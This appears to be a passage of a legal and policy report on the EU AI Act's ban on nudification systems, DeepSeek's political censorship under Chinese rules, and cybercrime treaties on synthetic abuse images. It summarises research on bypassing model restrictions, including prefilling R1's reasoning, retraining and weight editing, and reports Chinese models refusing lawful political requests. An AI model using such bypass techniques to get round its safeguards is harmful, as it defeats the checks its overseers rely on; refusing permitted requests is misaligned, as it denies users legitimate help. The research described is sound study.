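ClothOff would fail the test of intended purpose because it sells a service for undressing people in images, but Grok probably would not. xAI offers a "spicy" mode for adult content, which is not necessarily intended for undressing identifiable people without their consent. A case against Grok would have to rest on foreseeable results and missing safeguards. After January 2026, xAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen those results.

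Safeguards are therefore the main defence for a general-purpose generator. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, and detecting abuse. The standard they set is the state of the art, so a filter that was good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. How effective the safeguards must be is open to argument, because the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

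Under the recitals, the corrections that can reasonably be expected of an open-weight system's provider depend partly on how the system was released. That is fair to careful developers, who cannot recall a downloaded file, but it also means that releasing the weights reduces a developer's duty to correct misuse. Someone who adapts a downloaded image model to make nudes of a real person may also have modified it significantly, which would make it harder to hold the original provider responsible for the result.

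The ban on use is narrower, applying to deployers who use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. The ban can therefore apply to a business that offers an undressing service using someone else's model. It doesn't apply to a teenager who uses such a model on a classmate, so national criminal law has to cover that case.

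The new wording gives quite different answers from the British rules when applied to the pictures that Grok was making:

| Request | UK Online Safety Act, as Ofcom explained it in February 2026 | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a real woman's photo to put her in a bikini, and post it on X | X has duties if the picture counts as an intimate image, which is arguable | Not covered, because her intimate parts stay hidden |
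| Make a fake nude of her in a private session on Grok's website | No duty to prevent it, though age checks apply if it is pornographic | Covered, unless Grok has adequate safeguards |
| Make a nude of an adult who does not exist | Age checks, if it is pornographic | Not covered |
| Make a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist, in a private session | No duty to prevent it, though age checks apply if it is pornographic | Covered, unless Grok has adequate safeguards |

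The exclusion that matters most for the events of January covers realistic pictures of partly naked people, because many of the January images showed people in bikinis or underwear. The recitals expressly leave such pictures out of the ban if no intimate parts show and there is no sexually explicit activity. A provider could therefore comply with the ban while its chatbot kept generating images of strangers in swimwear. The victims would have to rely on data protection law, the Digital Services Act or national rules on privacy and image rights.

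### "Without right"

The ban on systems that make child abuse material has an exception where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law". The phrase "without right" comes from the 2011 directive, which requires member states to punish conduct involving such material when somebody commits it without right, and so leaves each state to decide who has a right. The recitals mention police who generate material for an investigation, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

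A provider needs that exception to comply with the rest of the rule. It has to show that its safeguards work, and the direct way to test them is to ask the system for the forbidden images. A tester who succeeds has made an illegal image, and may be committing a crime in a country without a clear defence for authorised testing. A company that operates across the EU therefore has a reason to test in whichever member state protects testers best. Users in the other member states also benefit from the safer system, so this is one of the few cases in which choosing the more lenient law seems harmless.

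### Servers, fines and the first steps

Moving servers does not help a provider avoid these bans, because they forbid placing the system on the EU market. xAI would be in the same position whether it served Europeans from Jakarta or Frankfurt.

xAI could instead stop offering the forbidden function in the EU, or withdraw Grok there altogether, and leave the model unchanged elsewhere. The ban requires nothing more, so geoblocking is one way to comply. The Act does not settle how effective such a block must be. If xAI shut out the whole EU and a student in Lyon got in through a VPN, it could argue that it had not placed Grok on the market there. If xAI only applied a stricter filter to European users, a VPN would look more like a foreseeable way around a safeguard, and under the recitals providers are expected to take foreseeable circumvention into account.

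The AI Act also avoids the division between X and xAI that limited Ofcom. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even if different companies in the group developed the model and the system. It also supervises systems embedded in very large platforms. The same office should therefore supervise both Grok inside X and the standalone app. The recitals make the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for the version inside X, which makes X's omission of Grok from its reports more significant.

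The AI Act's highest fines apply to these bans, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), but small and medium-sized companies pay at most €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If ClothOff's turnover matched the €3 million annual budget that its former employee described, its maximum fine would be €210,000. The penalty is therefore much lighter for the undressing apps that gave the ban its popular name than for a company like xAI, which has a European business to lose.

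The first steps have been administrative. The European Commission announced the start date of the AI Act's ban on nudification apps (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026) and opened a consultation on draft guidelines that runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Providers have to comply before the guidelines are final. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards they need. On the day the ban took effect, a grace period also ended for generators already on the EU market, which must now put a machine-readable mark in their output. The mark helps platforms recognise fakes, but only if the tool that made them follows the rule.

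Critics disagree about whether the ban was the right response. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not vigorously enforced its existing rules. She is right to doubt this for the images on X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. The ban adds more for standalone chatbots and small undressing sites, which the Act's strictest duties do not fit.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU ban does not go far enough. The researchers searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Eight were in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app.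 A gateway page may supply no AI system, so its owner can argue that the ban does not apply. The paper calls for the EU to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and to impose duties on the hosts, registrars and payment companies that small offshore sites depend on.

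## DeepSeek: one set of weights under Chinese and foreign law

The EU's new bans let a provider put its safeguards either in the model's training or in filters around the model. Chinese developers have a similar choice when they restrict political content. A filter on a company's servers affects only the people who use those servers, while a response trained into the weights reaches everyone who downloads them. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 both as a free app and as open weights. Researchers have since tested its models on DeepSeek's servers, other companies' servers and their own.

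### China's rules as a developer meets them

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans violent, obscene and false content, and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Some of these categories are broad enough to cover ordinary criticism of the government.

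Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content, a question American courts have left open under Section 230. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, report it and correct the fault by measures such as further training. Further training changes the weights, so a rule about services in China can alter the weights that people in other countries download.

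A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider serving the public to pass the assessment, according to the Library of Congress (2023). By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

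A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test their models for the assessment. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those in a second set it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing every question about China. The need to give acceptable answers may explain why Chinese models often state the official position instead of declining.

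Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to mark generated content as AI-made, with a visible or audible label for the user and hidden metadata in the file that identifies the provider. Social media platforms have to look for the metadata and warn their users. The service adds these labels after the model produces its output, so someone who runs the weights at home gets unlabelled content.

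Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those sold to other businesses through an API (a software interface). It exempts companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to that public. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* says the Measures require approval of every Chinese model before release, but the text is narrower. Under the Measures alone, a Chinese company could train an unrestricted model and offer it only abroad.

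Chinese companies don't seem to use this freedom much. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, from accounts set to New York. All three kept to Beijing's official positions, although the testers wrote in simplified Chinese, which may have made them look like mainland users. A separate foreign version would cost money, and mainland users might reach it. Even with the exemption, China's other laws, including its criminal law on subversion, still apply to a company in Hangzhou, whoever its customers are.

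### Where DeepSeek's models run

Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their clouds within weeks of its release, so users can get answers from DeepSeek's weights in three ways.

| Where the model runs | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Filters around the model | Where the user's questions go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app, website or API | Yes, since the mainland public can use them | DeepSeek's | China |
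| An American cloud company, for customers outside China | No | Whatever the cloud company adds | The cloud company's data centres |
| The user's own computer, outside China | No | None, unless the user adds some | They stay on the computer |

Under Article 20, the regulator can have other agencies block foreign services that reach the mainland public and break Chinese rules.

### What DeepSeek filters at the service

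Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters on five official Chinese chat sites in March 2025. They put 80 potentially sensitive questions to each site in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated each five times, and decrypted the traffic between the site and their browser. DeepSeek's site, then running its V3 model, blocked 35% of the questions at least once in English and 38% in either form of Chinese. Baidu's site blocked between 74% and 83%, and ByteDance's Doubao between 4% and 8%.

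The traffic showed that the filter was separate from the model. DeepSeek's site blocked some questions before the model had written anything. In other cases the model's answer reached the browser, sometimes nearly complete, before the site replaced it with an error message. This happened repeatedly with "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. The model had answered the question, so a foreign host running the same weights would have delivered the answer.

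DeepSeek also filters the API that foreign developers pay to use. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 646 politically sensitive prompts sent to R1 through the API, which sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

A company's filters can differ depending on whether a request arrives directly or through a reseller. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own API for its Kimi K2.6 model refused 20 questions about company accounts as "high risk". The researchers got answers to all 20 when they sent identical requests to Moonshot through a reseller. Three DeepSeek models also refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Persistent refusals were very rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts, but a bank that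 analyses Chinese companies could still run into them.

### What remains in the weights

R1 also censors its answers when people run it privately. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that at least one of three American models classified as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 prompts in English.

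R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97% of cases and refused outright in the rest. Either way, it skipped the written reasoning it normally produces first. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to other models related to R1.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
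|---|---|
| R1 | 100%, because the researchers selected the prompts for this |
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's cloud | 13.4% |
| R1, pushed into reasoning before it answers | 2.1% |
| Six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | 0.15% to 0.3% |
| R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version | 0% |

Because of how the prompts were selected, the table cannot show how often R1 censors questions in general. The selection also makes the other models look better, since nobody searched for the prompts that they censor. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 subjects. Censorship also varied by language. R1 censored nearly all of the 10,030 prompts when they were translated into Chinese, compared with 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

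The two studies establish that V3's weights contain some censorship and that DeepSeek's site adds more. Subtracting V3's 13% on Microsoft's cloud from the 35% that DeepSeek's site blocked would not measure the effect of the site's filter, because the studies used different questions and counted different things.

American government testers have measured slant as well as refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) adds that CAISI ran the weights itself, which rules out DeepSeek's filters as the cause. On one set of questions,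 DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

CAISI had a stake in the result, since the commerce secretary announced it with the words "American AI dominates". Yet its figures show that an English speaker using V3.1 on an American server would have encountered a Party narrative only slightly more often than with an American model, even on questions chosen to elicit such narratives.

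### Did the Chinese rules put it there?

None of these tests shows why the weights produce censored answers. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while the non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

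One of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM, was tested in a version released before the Measures took effect. It refused 10% of the questions, the lowest rate of the four. That would fit with the rules changing what companies did, but it is a single early model, and Pan and Xu make no causal claim.

Another explanation is the training data. Chinese censors have removed much of the dissenting material that models might otherwise have learned from, while official media publish a great deal. *State media control influences large language models* reports that extra training on Chinese state media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, says researchers found that the answers of two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's position when they were in Chinese. China's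 older censorship can therefore influence a model that no Chinese regulator has assessed.

### Removing the censorship

Anyone with the weights can change them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, identified about 300 censored topics, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about them and published the result as R1-1776. R1-1776 censored none of the R1dacted prompts and kept R1's scores on reasoning tests. Other groups have edited the weights directly to remove the parameters most closely linked to censorship, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

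Retraining also introduced mistakes. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer without changing the model, by starting its reasoning with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking". R1 had evidently learned a good deal that its stock answers left out. Two OpenAI models rated these answers more accurate than R1-1776's in 58% and 62.5% of cases. For example, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

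Models distilled from DeepSeek's mostly do not inherit their censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asserts that R1's censorship transfers to the models distilled from it, but Naseh and colleagues found it in no more than 0.3% of those models' answers. It can transfer if the training data contains it. When they added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the new model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reports a newer case, in which the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. CTGT tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, and the new one did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model had denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's said there was. The test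 covered only this one pair of models.

Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, are much less optimistic. They tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese weights, and concluded that none was completely free of what the Communist Party calls "information guidance", the shaping of opinion by selecting and framing information. They found it even in versions of DeepSeek after developers had removed the refusals.

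The disagreement is partly about what counts as censorship. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers, which are easy to recognise. Colville and colleagues looked for slanted framing, which can appear in answers that are neither, and they covered subjects well beyond Taiwan and Tiananmen, such as religion and China's view of human rights. But their study is qualitative, and a Swedish government agency that counters foreign propaganda funded it, so it is better evidence that slant survives than of how much survives.

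### Newer Chinese models

Refusals have become a less reliable measure of censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared nine open-weight models and found that newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen refuse less but steer their answers more. Qwen3.5 refused none of the sensitive questions but had the highest steering score. A company that checks only for refusals would conclude that Qwen3.5 is uncensored.

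Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures do not show that Kimi was worse than the DeepSeek models in the earlier report, because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, but they suggest that a foreign user's exposure to the talking points depends heavily on language.

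Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the restrictions concern China rather than politics in general, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. In English, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max together refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for a Chinese city.

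The four American models also refused more requests about China (23%) than about the foreign democracy (0%). The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion, and they were stricter about organising even when the activity supported the government. The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller when the requests were in Chinese, partly because the models gave evasive answers more often, and these did not count as refusals. Evasive answers made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English.

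Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' filters as refusals, so they cannot say how much of this comes from the weights. A foreign company choosing a Chinese model would need to know, because it can run the model without the filter but has to retrain the weights. To find out, it would have to test the weights on its own servers and in its customers' languages.

### Italy, Berlin and the users' data

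European regulators have acted against DeepSeek over personal data, not political content. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what data they collected, why, and where they stored it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

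The companies' answer was weak because Italians had been downloading the app, which was enough to bring it under the General Data Protection Regulation. The data protection authority used the same law against ClothOff later that year. DeepSeek did eventually deal with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate inquiry after the company committed to warning users more clearly that its answers could be false.

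Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek sending users' personal data to China. The GDPR allows a company to send personal data out of the EU only if the data stays protected to a comparable standard. The EU has not recognised China as offering such protection, so DeepSeek needed other safeguards. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that it had any, and cited Chinese authorities' wide access to companies' data. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from the German app stores, and it did none of these.

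DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. As with the undressing apps, the regulator turned to the suppliers because the operator was out of reach. The two companies had to examine the report promptly and decide whether to remove the app, but they did not have to agree with her.

Foreign hosting removes this objection. A German company that uses R1 in a European data centre sends no questions to China, and if someone runs it on a laptop, the questions never leave the machine. Microsoft treats the DeepSeek app and the R1 model differently for much the same reason. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app because of the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would shape the answers. Microsoft was selling R1 on its own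 cloud at the time. Smith said the company had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but did not explain how. As host, Microsoft also has its own duties under the European regulation for how it handles the questions.

### Whose law decides the answer

The law of the host's country prevails. No Chinese rule requires Microsoft or a student in Lyon to keep R1's restrictions, and Perplexity broke no Chinese rule on AI services by removing them for customers outside the mainland. This is an easy form of arbitrage for a foreign host, which gets a capable model trained by a Chinese company and can drop the political restrictions that the company must apply at home. The chip controls that drove Chinese developers abroad work differently, because they apply to a chip wherever it is installed.

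In practice, a model's weights often determine what a chatbot says about Taiwan or Tiananmen, because most democracies have no law on how it must describe them. Without such a law, the trained-in answer stays unless the host has a reason to pay for retraining, and a company that uses a Chinese model to write software or sort invoices has little reason to. Colville and colleagues see this as a gap in the EU AI Act, since Europeans could receive Chinese government narratives from a European chatbot without knowing which model it was built on. A duty to disclose the underlying model would help those users more than a ban on the DeepSeek app, because a ban would leave the weights in circulation.

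The host's law matters much more when it imposes requirements. A German host would have to stop its model from denying the Holocaust, however the developer had trained it. A Shanghai company offering R1-1776 to the Chinese public would have to pass the security assessment and restore much of what Perplexity had removed.

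## The Budapest Convention and the UN Convention against Cybercrime

Perplexity could remove R1's political restrictions because American law does not require them. Similarly, someone whose images are illegal in one country can use a host in another where they are legal. Governments have tried to reduce such legal differences through two cybercrime treaties. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, but it is not yet in force.

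### What the states promise

A criminal-law treaty punishes nobody directly. The states that join it promise to change their own laws and to help each other. The text of the UN treaty, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), contains four main promises, which closely resemble those made at Budapest:

- Each state makes the listed acts crimes under its own law when someone commits them intentionally and "without right". The UN list includes hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images. Companies that take part must also face penalties, though a state can make these civil or administrative.
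- Each state claims jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory. It may also claim those that its nationals commit or suffer abroad.
- Each state gives its police the power to have data preserved, to order its disclosure and to search computers. The UN treaty allows a preservation order to last up to 90 days and lets states make it renewable.
- States help each other with investigations. This mutual legal assistance means that one state gathers evidence or takes legal steps at another's request, usually through an office that each government names for the purpose.

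The list of crimes is a minimum that states may go beyond, and each state still writes its own definitions and defences.

Similar criminal laws make assistance easier to obtain, because many states insist on dual criminality, meaning they help prosecute an act only if it is a crime in both countries. Both treaties relax this condition. The conduct must be criminal in both countries, but the crime need not have the same name. A state also generally cannot demand dual criminality before ordering a host to preserve data for a foreign investigation, though it can raise the objection later, when the foreign prosecutor asks for the data.

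Under the UN treaty, a state that refuses extradition only because the suspect is its own national must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the state seeking extradition asks. Belarus, where ClothOff's alleged operators come from, signed the treaty in October 2025. If Belarus ratified it, this duty could apply to cases involving sexual images of real girls, though its prosecutors could still decide not to bring charges.

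### Images of children who do not exist

Article 9 of the Budapest Convention covers making child pornography in order to distribute it by computer, as well as offering, distributing, procuring and possessing it. The term includes pictures of real minors, pictures of people who appear to be minors, and "realistic images representing a minor". The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty gives altered photographs and wholly computer-made pictures as examples of the last category. The article therefore covers such images when they come from an image generator, although its drafters finished work two decades before such generators existed.

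A state can opt out of much of this by entering a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept part of a treaty it joins. Article 9 allows reservations on procuring, possession, people who only appear to be minors, and realistic images. Eight states have limited or excluded coverage of realistic images, according to a list kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency: Andorra, Argentina, Chile, Japan, Peru, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and the United States.

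Their reasons differ. Peru said that its law protects the sexual freedom of minors and that no minor takes part in making such pictures. The United States accepted the clause only as far as its constitution allows, and gave the distribution of obscene material as an example of what it does punish. The United Kingdom said that Scotland had no offence covering a realistic image that was not derived from a photograph of a real person. Japan accepted the clause only as far as its child pornography law applied.

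No EU country is among the eight, but several, including Denmark and Hungary, opted out of the clause on people who appear to be minors. Switzerland, which is not in the EU, also opted out.

A reservation limits a state's obligations to other states, but its own law may be stricter. English law on pseudo-photographs goes well beyond the United Kingdom's obligations under the Budapest Convention. States can also withdraw reservations, as Argentina did in 2018 with one on possession.

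The Council of Europe took a firmer position in its 2007 convention on the sexual abuse of children, the Lanzarote Convention. It lets a state exempt the making and possession, but not the distribution, of material that consists only of simulated representations or realistic images of a child who does not exist. Its explanatory report warned that technology could already produce extremely lifelike pictures without any child, and advised governments not to let their reservations cover such pictures. That advice applies directly to AI-made CSAM but is not binding. All the Council's members have joined the Lanzarote Convention, so the British and Andorran reservations to the Budapest Convention matter less than they seem to.

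Article 14 of the UN treaty has a broader definition than the Budapest Convention but also allows a broader exception. It covers visual material that "depicts, describes or represents any person under 18" in real or simulated sexual activity, and does not require the picture to look realistic. A state may add written and audio material. Under Article 14(3), a state may also limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person", which excludes material showing wholly synthetic children from the whole offence, including distribution.

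A deepfake that puts a real girl's face on a generated body still represents an existing person, so Article 14(3) of the UN convention does not let a state exclude it from the offence. A state can exclude it under the Budapest Convention's reservation on realistic images, because the explanatory report puts altered photographs in that category. The UN treaty therefore sets the higher minimum for deepfakes of real children.

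| | Budapest Convention | Lanzarote Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the basic offence cover a wholly synthetic child? | Yes, if the image is realistic | Yes | Yes, even if it is not realistic |
| What can a state leave out? | All acts involving such images | Making and possessing them | All acts involving such images |
| Must it announce the choice? | Yes, by reservation | Yes, by reservation | Article 14 does not require it |

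The difference in the last row makes the UN exception harder to track. Anyone can read the Budapest reservations and see which states limited their commitments. Article 14(3) of the UN convention instead lets a state write the limit into its own law, so a prosecutor would have to read each country's criminal code to find out which states have done so. The UN convention does require states to report on their legislation to a conference of the parties, which could eventually produce a list of those states.

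Neither cybercrime treaty has an offence specifically for making an image generator. Their articles on illegal tools cover hacking tools and passwords. A supplier who intentionally helps a customer make child sexual abuse images could be an accomplice. However, the British offence for models designed to make such images and the EU's planned equivalent go further than either treaty requires, so a developer who supplies such a model from a country outside the UK and EU may be committing no crime there.

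### Whether Article 16 covers deepfakes of adults

The Budapest Convention has no offence on intimate images of adults. Article 16 of the UN treaty requires states to punish people who share such images without consent. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of an adult, "made by any means", that is sexual in nature and shows the person's sexual parts or sexual activity. The image must have been "private at the time of the recording", and the person must still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the offence took place.

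Suppose a man in Lyon takes a colleague's holiday photo from her public Instagram page, uses an undressing app to turn it into a nude, and posts the result. The words "made by any means" help the prosecution, since they could include software. The other conditions are much harder to meet. A recording normally captures something that happened, but she was never naked in front of a camera, and the body in the picture is not hers. There was also no private moment to record, because the source photo was public and the naked scene did not take place.

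A court might stretch the wording because the harm to her is similar, but courts usually interpret criminal laws narrowly. The result could differ if the man had stolen a real private nude and used AI to animate it, because the original recording would meet the conditions. Most deepfakes start from ordinary photographs, so they probably fall outside Article 16.

States may still ban deepfakes, and Article 16 of the UN treaty expressly leaves room for other measures. The omission matters more when police need evidence from abroad. The treaty provides for sharing electronic evidence about the offences it lists and about any "serious crime", one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Publishing a sexual deepfake online carries up to three years in prison in France, and the US Take It Down Act allows up to two when the victim is an adult, so neither offence qualifies as a serious crime.

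The Budapest Convention has no such threshold. Its parties help each other collect electronic evidence of any criminal offence, which is why American and French investigators could use it against CFAKE. It is therefore more useful than the UN convention for deepfakes of adults, even though it does not mention intimate images.

Sharing a fake nude is not one of the Budapest Convention's listed offences, and for unlisted offences a state may reserve the right to refuse even to preserve data if it expects that dual criminality will not be met. WIPO lists about twenty states with reservations or declarations of this kind, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. If one of them did not criminalise sharing fake nudes, it could let a host delete the account records before a foreign prosecutor could obtain them.

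### One image in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a man in state A generates a photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist. He uploads it to a host in state B, and somebody in state C views it. All three states have joined the UN convention, but only C prohibits the image, because A and B have limited their child sexual abuse material offence to existing children and have no other law against it.

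| What C wants | Rule in the UN treaty | If only C forbids the image | If all three forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prosecute the viewer | C has jurisdiction over offences on its territory | C needs no help | Same |
| B to preserve the file and account records | B cannot insist on dual criminality for a listed offence | B keeps them for at least 60 days | Same |
| B to hand over the records | B may refuse without dual criminality | B decides for itself | B must help, unless it has another ground for refusal |
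| B to remove the image | B must act as far as its domestic law allows | B's law probably gives it no basis | B can use its own law against the image |
| A to extradite the maker | The act must be a crime in both states | A has no duty to extradite | A extradites under its own conditions, or refers a citizen's case to its prosecutors |

Relying only on its own ban, C can convict the viewer and get a promise that the evidence will be preserved for two months. It can also order its internet providers to block the page, and it can arrest the maker if he visits. B might object even to preserving the data, arguing that its version of the offence does not cover images of non-existent children. The treaty does not expressly resolve that objection. If A, B and C already have a separate treaty on mutual legal assistance, its rules generally replace most of those in the table.

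The result changes if B has an obscenity law. Dual criminality depends on the conduct, so B's law need not mention children. A German request about someone selling such images from Japan or the United States could meet the test, since both countries punish the distribution of obscene material. A request about someone who only kept the images at home might fail. A commercial host therefore has few options, because it would need a country that has limited its child abuse offence and has no obscenity law that covers the image.

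If the image is instead a fake nude of an adult, and neither A nor B bans what its makers and host do, C is worse off. It may have no right under the UN treaty to ask for data to be preserved unless it punishes the offence with at least four years in prison. Operators choosing a host for adult deepfakes therefore gain more from differences between national laws than operators dealing in child abuse images.

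### Russia's proposals and the final text

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. It objected in particular to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another with the consent of a person who can lawfully disclose it, without asking the other government. Russia pressed for a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to set up a committee to write one.

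Russia wanted the UN treaty to cover speech as well as computer crime. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia's proposals included "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", while the final text covers offences such as hacking and fraud. Russia disagreed with parts of the final text and planned to ratify it with reservations. The government was due to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026.

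The negotiators failed to agree at what should have been their last session, in early 2024, and met again that summer. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), an analysis of the summer meeting, identifies the collection and sharing of electronic evidence as the main aim of many governments. The treaty gave those governments a broad rule on evidence, which its subtitle also mentions. The committee approved the text in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December.

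The UN presented the treaty as the end of five years' work with input from civil society, academics and companies, according to Global Issues' *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the adoption, but many of those groups criticized the treaty.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

States began signing the treaty in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Signing shows an intention to join, but a state is bound only once it ratifies, which usually requires its parliament's approval. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026, including two-thirds of EU members, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The United States had not signed. Three states had ratified, and the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

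More states signed the UN convention during 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists signatures by Germany in June, Canada in July, and the Netherlands, India and Norway in late September. India's signature matters because India has stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia and China, which both signed the UN treaty in Hanoi, have also stayed out. States can sign at UN headquarters until 31 December 2026 and can still join after that.

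The UN Convention against Cybercrime could take some time to reach the 40 ratifications it needs, though the three in the first year are not a reliable guide. The UN convention against organised crime also needed 40 and reached that number about two and a half years after states first signed it.

The first three states to ratify all attached statements, which the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* reproduces:

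- Qatar rejected Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images. It regards them as incompatible with Islamic sharia, its legislation and its social and cultural values.
- Azerbaijan will punish interference with data only when it causes serious harm. It accepts the treaty as a legal basis for extradition.
- Viet Nam declared that the treaty does not apply directly in its courts, so it will carry out the provisions through its own law and agreements with other states. It will use the treaty for extradition only with states that do the same.

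None of the three fully accepts the treaty's procedure for taking disputes to the International Court of Justice.

Because of Qatar's reservation, other parties cannot require it under the treaty to criminalise the conduct those articles describe. The reservation does not show that Qatar tolerates such images, since it could still ban sexual material generally. A request for evidence might still succeed if Qatar punished the same conduct under another law.

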